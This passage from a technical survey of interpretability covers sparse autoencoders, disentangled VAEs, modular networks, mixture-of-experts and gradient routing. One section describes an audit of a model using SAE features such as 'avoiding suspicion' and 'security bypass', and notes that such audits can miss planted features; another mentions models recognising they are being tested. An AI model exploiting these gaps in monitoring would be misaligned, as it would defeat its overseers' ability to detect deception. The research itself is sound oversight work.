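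The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 entries from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that used the one or five features most closely related to a concept. The editing test checks whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

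| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues give the random baselines 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same dictionary. One scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on editing, and another scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

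The baseline whose directions can move is also not purely random, so real learning could explain some of its success. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can rotate towards it until its similarity with its starting point falls to the limit of 0.8, which raises its similarity with the feature to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Probing accuracy fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Both remained fairly close to the results of full training, so learning of this kind explains only part of the baseline's performance.

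In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that trained SAEs learn nothing. The tests did not cover transcoders.

### Randomly initialised transformers

A second kind of control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe and test 100 features from each SAE.

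In the larger models, the features of random and trained networks received similar interpretability scores. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

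The likely explanation is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it occurs. An SAE can find a direction for the word "Tuesday" in those activations, and a language model can correctly describe it. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

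The researcher agarriga, who is sympathetic to sparse autoencoders, interprets this result in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* mainly as evidence that automatic labelling is still poor. This interpretation is consistent with the data, since a label such as "the word Tuesday" earns a high score without indicating that the network learned anything. But it doesn't support using those scores to show that a dictionary reflects what a model has learned.

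### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK, the architecture that did best on synthetic data, was less consistent across seeds than ReLU with the simple sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

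Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features fail to reappear when a dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most of the variation was between features, with many reappearing in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none.

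The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four unstable features removed for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency.

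Individual unstable directions changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. SAEs trained with different seeds appear to describe that region using different sets of directions. If a model represents a concept with a flat or curved region instead of a single line, an SAE has many equally good ways to cover it.

Gerasimov and colleagues used this finding to build a better dictionary. They pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Reproducibility is still limited evidence, because SAEs biased toward frequent features will find the same ones and miss the same rare ones.

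### Comparisons with simpler tools

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful if it let researchers do something that methods that need fewer resources cannot. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 classification datasets. The experimenters expected SAE features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data, because a probe built from meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

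Most of the tests simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measured the effect of adding SAE probes to the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled or shifted data, where validation results are a poor guide, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

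Such a probe can go wrong by using unrelated features. One probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials in scientific experiments. On sentences in other languages, it did better with only the most relevant feature than with eight.

Smith and colleagues obtained a similar result on a task closer to alignment. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks. A linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data, and a probe with about 20 features fit it but generalised worse than the linear probe. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction error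 contained relevant information. The dictionary did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model to work a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAEs scored poorly, and prompting the model worked best.

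Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels were largely at fault. *AxBench* used automatic descriptions from a public database. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active in many posts tagged "baseball" and few others, they labelled it "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but remained below prompting.

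This answers part of the criticism by showing that some SAE features affect the output as a good label predicts. The features also kept most of their steering ability when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped selecting them by their effect on the output. But the method starts from the features that best match some tag, whereas a practitioner usually starts with a concept and may find no good feature for it. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which has its own set of concepts. Prompting, too, scored higher on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. In a separate benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers steered a Llama model towards a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations in two languages scored 84.5, and the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3, although the two operated at different layers.

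The relabelling also needs a large labelled dataset, so it loses the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they can be trained without labels. The remaining advantage is that one dictionary might be reused for many concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, better suited to checking what a feature represents than to use in products.

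One attempt to fix the dictionaries is the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations several times, using progressively larger parts of its dictionary. This encourages general features in the smallest part and specific ones in the rest. Smith and colleagues considered it a substantial advance against absorption. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, it found somewhat more medium-frequency features but still recovered less than a tenth of all features. A lower reconstruction error is not enough to show progress, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that it may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

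### Audits and the laboratories' change of course

A dictionary is more useful than a probe to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. Anthropic used an SAE this way when it examined Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained the SAE on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. The features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which features mattered for a particular action, the auditors used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a feature's strength changed slightly.

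Auditors can use such a feature to decide what to investigate. If "avoiding suspicion" is active while a model edits a file, they can read the transcript more closely, suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. The label may still be too broad, since the same feature might respond to a novel about a burglar. The absence of worrying active features is weak evidence of safety, because the SAEs missed many planted features in the synthetic tests.

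Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, after its probing experiments, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They also cited negative results from other groups and the lack of clear cases in which SAEs beat good baselines. They had similar doubts about transcoders. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets.

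By December 2025 the team had shifted its interpretability work as a whole from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which researchers can measure progress, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods. The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, but noted in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental work on SAEs remained a low priority.

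Anthropic's course is less clear. Potts, a co-author of *AxBench* and a long-standing critic of SAEs, dates the company's shift towards transcoders and related sparse methods to March 2025, but its auditors still used an SAE on Mythos Preview a year later. Potts also thinks the field overreacted twice, first by settling on SAEs without much evidence that they worked, and then by abandoning them abruptly when prominent supporters expressed doubts.

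## Disentangled autoencoders and the limits of unsupervised structure

Several years before sparse dictionaries became popular, image researchers tried to build readable structure into a network by changing its training objective. They hoped to learn a disentangled representation without labels. In such a representation, each number tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's size, position or colour, and stays the same when the other factors change. As with sparse autoencoders, the results depended heavily on the random seed, and a theorem about what can be learned from data helps explain why.

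### From the variational autoencoder to β-VAE

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and rebuilds the input from that list. In the variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent. The network then draws a value z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image x from the drawn values. Training maximises

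average of ln p(x | z) − KL

The first term is higher when the decoder's output makes the original image more probable, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image is from a fixed prior, in which every latent is an independent standard Gaussian. For one latent it is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its KL is zero. A latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a KL of about 3.8. The KL term therefore penalizes storing information. Storing it lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction improves enough to outweigh the penalty.

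Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied this charge by a constant β:

average of ln p(x | z) − β × KL

When β is 1, the model is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to separate the factors of variation, because a higher penalty forces the network to find an efficient code and the prior pulls the latents towards independence. If size and position vary independently in the data, giving each its own latent seems the natural way to satisfy both pressures.

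The researchers tested the models on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, covering every combination of shape, position, scale and rotation. To score a model, they took pairs of images that shared one factor, averaged the differences between their latents, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor. The classifier was 99.2% accurate for a β-VAE with β set to 4, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE and 84.9% for principal component analysis, a standard linear method.

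The price was often a blurred reconstruction, and some models lost factors that changed only a few pixels. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains the blur by splitting the average KL in two:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

β multiplies two terms. The first, I(x; z), is the amount of information the latents carry about the image. The second is the distance between the latents' distribution over the whole dataset, q(z), and the independent prior, p(z). Only the second term encourages independence, so raising β to strengthen it also discards detail. A later method, FactorVAE, adds a separate penalty on dependence between latents. *DynamicVAE* (2020) reports good disentanglement and better reconstructions from varying β during training, even with values below 1, so the trade-off between disentanglement and detail may come more from keeping β fixed than from disentanglement itself.

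Too high a β also harms disentanglement, because it leaves the network too little capacity and forces several factors into one latent. Higgins and colleagues used values from 4 for the shapes to 250 for photographs of celebrities. Training needed no labels, but picking a good model relied on human judgement. They recommended choosing β with a small set of labels or, failing that, by watching how the image changed as each latent varied.

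### Rotating the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that some such help is necessary. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many transformations turn these factors into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every original factor. A decoder that undoes the transformation before drawing the image produces the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that has only the images cannot determine which set of variables generated them.

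A two-dimensional Gaussian shows how this works. Suppose an object's size s and position p are independent standard Gaussians, measured from their averages. Their joint density is proportional to e^(−(s² + p²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane doesn't change it. A rotation by 45° gives

u = (s + p)/√2 and v = (p − s)/√2

Since u² + v² = s² + p², u and v are independent standard Gaussians too.

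| Image | Size s, position p | Rotated u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, centred | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Larger, centred | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Average size, to the right | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Larger, to the right | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

A decoder that receives u and v can compute s = (u − v)/√2 and p = (u + v)/√2 and draw the same picture. But enlarging the object changes both u and v, so neither represents size alone. More data would not help because, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, even an infinite sample reveals only the distribution of the images, which is the same whether the model uses s and p or u and v.

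The same problem arises when the factors follow a non-Gaussian distribution. One can convert each value to its percentile, convert the percentile to a Gaussian value, rotate, and convert back. The decoder has to be flexible enough to undo these steps, and a deep network usually is.

The theorem does not rule out a network biased toward the right axes, and β-VAE has such a bias because its encoder adds noise to each latent separately. Suppose a good reconstruction needs the position to within 0.1 but the size only to within 0.5. If the latents match the prior overall, the average KL of each is −ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise, so storing the two factors separately gives a total KL of 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. In the rotated version, noise in either latent disturbs the position, so both need a σ of 0.1 and the total is 4.6. A larger β gives this difference more weight in the loss.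 But if the reconstruction needs both factors equally precisely, the totals are equal and the bias disappears. The network's bias helps only when the data suit it, which is why Locatello and colleagues say that assumptions about both the network and the data are necessary.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They scored the models with six published measures of disentanglement.

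The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, differences in the seed led a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

Researchers could not reliably identify the successful runs without labels, because reconstruction error and other unsupervised measures did not reliably predict disentanglement. Good settings also transferred poorly to a different dataset and measure. When the experimenters took the setting that had scored best and trained a model with a new seed, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure. When both the dataset and the measure were different, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

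Another problem was that the penalties apply to the sampled values z, whereas researchers normally use the means μ as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated but the means more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

Advocates of disentanglement had argued that it would let classifiers trained on the resulting representations learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this negative result because few of their models were well disentangled. They did not test whether the representations were easier for people to interpret.

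### Information that fixes the axes

Disentanglement research progressed again when researchers added information that distinguishes the true axes from rotated ones. Labels provide this information directly. In the example above, size is a weighted sum of u and v, so two images with exactly known sizes are normally enough to solve for the two weights. Real labels are noisy and real mixtures are nonlinear, but *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that very few labels, even imprecise ones, were enough to select good models from a set trained without labels. Using the labels during training worked even better. Concept anchoring also takes advantage of how few labels are needed.

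Pairs of examples can replace labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) trains on pairs of images that share some factors but not all, without knowing which factors they share or how many. Suppose an object moves from position 0 to position 2 and keeps its size. On the true axes only one variable changes, by 2, while on the rotated axes both change by 1.41. Training that favours changing few variables within each pair therefore favours the true axes. If the experimenter caused the change, for instance with a robot arm, the pair also shows which variable to call "position", provided nothing else moved. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues worked out when several forms of weak supervision, including pairs matched on a factor and pairs ranked by one, guarantee disentanglement.

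A third source of information is a change in the conditions that produce the data. This idea comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the study of how to recover independent sources from their mixtures. Recovery is possible when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, but it is generally impossible when the mixing is nonlinear, for much the same reason as in the theorem. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that an additional observed variable, such as time, can make the sources recoverable, or "identifiable".

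The rotated Gaussian shows why. Suppose that on some days the variance of size rises from 1 to 4, while the variance of position stays at 1. Size and position remain uncorrelated, but the covariance of u and v becomes (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so u and v are no longer independent. Proofs for nonlinear mixing need more varied conditions than the two in this example. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extended the approach to VAEs.

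### Paired texts for language models

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of pairs to text. Its autoencoder takes the difference between a language model's activations on two texts and describes it with as few changes as possible. For example, two descriptions of spectacles might differ in colour and material but not in shape. Whatever the texts share cancels out, so the autoencoder only has to account for the concepts that vary.

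Joshi and colleagues proved that this recovers the varying concepts, apart from their order and scale, under several assumptions. The model must encode concepts linearly, the varying concepts must not outnumber the activation dimensions, and no two concepts can always change together. The table shows the correlation between learned and labelled concepts for Gemma 2 2B, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary SAE comes from Gemma Scope, and the probe had access to the labels.

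| Data | Paired autoencoder | Ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changed | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and untruthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method of Joshi and colleagues has its large advantage on correlated concepts in single words, a dataset built to have known factors. On refusal, its lead over the ordinary SAE is smaller than the variation between runs, and the probe does far better than either. The correlation is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. When Joshi and colleagues allowed more latents than there were varying concepts, the correlation dropped substantially while steering accuracy rose. They do not claim that their method is better than SAEs in general.

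### How far the theorem limits sparse dictionaries

An SAE's linear decoder rules out most of the transformations in the theorem, but not rotation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) considers activations h = Gc, where c is a list of independent standard Gaussian concepts and G is a matrix. The distribution of h depends only on GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR, where R is any rotation, leaves this product unchanged because RRᵀ is the identity matrix.

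Sparsity removes this freedom to rotate. If size and position are rarely both nonzero, most data points lie along two lines, and a rotation would visibly move those lines. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out SAEs, as long as the model's features really are sparse and linear. Where a model stores information densely, the freedom returns, which would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features from different seeds occupy much the same region.

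Superposition adds another ambiguity. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 at full strength add up to the same vector as feature 2 at a strength of about 0.62. Even an analyst who knew all five directions could not tell these cases apart. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a condition that rules out such overlaps. If up to k features can be active at once, no set of 2k or fewer directions may be linearly dependent. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the pentagon meets the condition for one active feature but not for two.

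Zhou and Klindt prove that the individual factors are recoverable from a trained classifier's activations when this condition holds and the network has enough neurons for its task. Learning the dictionary without supervision was harder in their synthetic tests, where the correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 with one factor active at a time and fell as more became active. They also prove that a network with too few neurons will generally encode the factors nonlinearly, which violates the assumption behind a dictionary of straight directions.

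In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compare the instability of SAEs to the earlier problem with disentanglement. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well and still select different features for the same input. Their positive result requires accurate reconstruction, varied combinations of features, and nearly perpendicular directions among the features that are active in any two inputs.

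The paper modifies a TopK SAE in three steps to get closer to these conditions. The table shows the overlap in active features between two seeds, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Penalty for overlapping directions added | 0.49 | 0.53 |
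| Encoder with several steps added | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Features in the synthetic data could have negative strengths, which put standard TopK at a disadvantage because it cannot represent them. The full version was almost perfectly consistent on these data. On the language model, it reconstructed the activations better than standard TopK but was slightly less consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility is that the language model's activations lack the structure built into the synthetic data, which were sparse sums of fixed directions.

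Barez and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the language model itself around a fixed SAE could help. The model's activations become sparse combinations of directions with little overlap, so each activation has a unique description in terms of the dictionary. After fine-tuning, the dictionary describes the changed model, whose structure is partly imposed. Early work of this kind has largely preserved the model's performance.

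## Networks built from modules

Disentangled autoencoders are meant to give single numbers in a representation a known meaning, and modular networks extend this idea to whole parts of the model. Dividing a network into parts is easy, but getting each part to do a separate job that a person can name is much harder. The difficulty resembles the problem of rotated axes, because many divisions of labour produce the same output, and a loss that depends only on the output doesn't favour the one the designer intended.

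### Assembling a network from a question

Neural module networks give each module a job before training. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) used them to answer questions about images in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. A parser, a program that identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence, turns each question into a tree, which determines which small networks to connect. For "What colour is the dog?", a module that finds dogs produces an attention map, which gives a weight to each region of the image. A "describe" module then uses the image and the map to name the colour. For "Is there a dog?", the map goes to a "measure" module, which *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) explains handles existence and counting from the map alone. The modules train together on questions and answers.

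This makes errors easier to trace. If the network answers "brown" for a white dog and the map highlights a brown sofa, the module that locates the dog probably caused the error. But training rewards only the final answer, so the dog module may not learn to find dogs. The answer also depended on a recurrent network that processed the whole question, which could bias the answer toward a likely guess, such as brown for a dog's color.

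*Visual Question Answering* (2016), another survey, reports that module networks generally did better than their rivals on compositional questions, but that the simplified layouts discarded some grammatical cues. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that predicts a layout for each question. Their system made nearly 50% fewer errors than the best attention-based systems on CLEVR, a dataset designed to test compositional questions.

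General-purpose models nevertheless displaced module networks, probably because a module network needs someone to choose its set of operations and needs a layout for every input, while a transformer needs neither. These requirements can be met for questions about coloured shapes, but nobody has a list of the operations needed to continue an arbitrary piece of text.

### Specialisation on known rules

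If designers can't list the jobs, they might hope that training will assign them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks with known parts. In the simplest task, the network receives two numbers and the index c of a rule, and has to compute

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own α and β. The experimenters gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, so perfect specialisation meant one module per rule. They compared four designs.

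| Design | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | The modules' own confidence scores, based on the numbers and the rule index |
| Modular-op | A gate that receives only the rule index |
| GT-Modular | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule |

The study covered about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, including versions built from attention and recurrent networks. The design with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest with many rules. The ordinary modular design beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better.

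The modular networks often left some modules almost unused while others covered several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case of this "collapse" as 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the least-used module's share of use. With four modules, the score is 0.6 if the least-used module gets 10% of the use, and 0 if all four are used equally. Collapse and specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate only the rule index helped only slightly, even though the index was enough to choose the right module.

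A modular network could have represented the perfectly specialised solution, but training did not produce it. The experiments had unlimited data but no tuning of the training settings for each model, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. They also show that using all modules equally is a poor sign of specialisation, because choosing modules at random avoids collapse completely without making any module specialise.

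In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules that had formed in ordinary networks without being designed in. They trained masks that kept only the weights a trained network needed for one operation. Common architectures often did not reuse the same weights when the same operation appeared in a different place.

### Penalties on connections

Another approach makes connections between parts expensive. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the loss:

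λ × (sum over connections of |weight| × length)

A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 incurs the same penalty as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Training therefore favours short connections, and neurons that work together tend to form visible clusters. The method produced readable structure on simple tasks such as computing symbolic formulas.

Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a related penalty on connections between clusters, regardless of where the neurons are. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that this produced smaller circuits but did not increase task specialisation. This is plausible because two clusters can satisfy the penalty equally well whether each does half of every task or each has its own task. Like sparse weights, these penalties mainly limit how much an analyst has to trace.

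### What the experts in a mixture specialise in

Modules became common in large language models mainly because they save computation. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a set of separate MLPs, the experts, replaces the single MLP in a layer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero if the expert didn't run. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, because the router otherwise tends to rely on a few experts. Gao and colleagues note that designers typically optimise experts and routers for this balance and not for semantic transparency.

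Neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models seem easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 MoE and dense models. A single neuron from an MoE model often identified a concept nearly as well as a larger group of neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was greater in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours MoE models, because their probes only had to classify tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. Herbst and colleagues conclude that whole experts also specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

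In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found experts less unified. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they selected the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 randomly selected features would cover about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features covered 11.3 clusters on average, and 10.8 in a second model, OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related but span many topics. This result depends on automatic feature descriptions, which have the weaknesses discussed earlier.

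Load balancing may be partly responsible. If a training batch contains only a few documents, the router has to spread tokens on the same topic across many experts to use them evenly. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated topics interfere less when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together, which is the argument for superposition applied to experts.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found specialised parts in six models, but the boundaries between experts didn't separate these parts cleanly. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on text from one domain, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for a domain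 were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also served other domains, which helps explain why experts can look both specialised and mixed.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we should not expect routing to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added a weak objective of this kind without labelling any topics. Their method averages the router's scores over a whole document and picks a pool of experts, for example 32 out of 128. The router then has to select each token's eight experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that work on the same subject are trained together. Wang and colleagues had to balance the experts' load across many documents, because balancing it within a few documents conflicted with the shared pools and made training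 unstable.

They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, on 1 trillion tokens. When they kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard MoE model. With 12.5% of the experts, it fell by about 3 points, compared with about 15 for the standard model. The groups of experts corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and code, while the standard model's experts followed lower-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation.

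The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard one on four of five groups of benchmarks and slightly above it on the fifth. Researchers also still have to identify which experts serve which subject, although a single worked example can be enough to select a useful group.

### Sending updates to chosen parameters

Gradient routing lets researchers decide in advance where a model will learn something. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight to reduce the loss on that example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example. They can do this by replacing an activation a with

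m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum equals a whatever m is, so the model's prediction doesn't change. If m is 0, however, no update flows back through that activation. Researchers can thus confine what the model learns from virology texts to a reserved set of neurons, and delete those neurons after training.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to encode images of handwritten digits as 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0–4. Ordinary training does not separate the digits this way. Even an autoencoder trained on only one of the two groups could reconstruct the other well, because digits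 share many features.

The routing also affected related data that nobody had labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed updates for the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Features that form in the reserved part of the network also help to predict related, unrouted text, so training is less likely to produce them elsewhere in the network.

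In their largest model, which had 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss on general web text (by 1.94) even more than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After brief retraining on general text and then on two biology examples, the remaining increases were 0.03 on the web text and 0.18 on the biology texts.

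In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the method less disruptive by masking weight gradients instead of activation gradients. They also trained the model to work without its reserved part. The table shows their procedure for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
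| Labelled as another topic | Reserved weights set to zero | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

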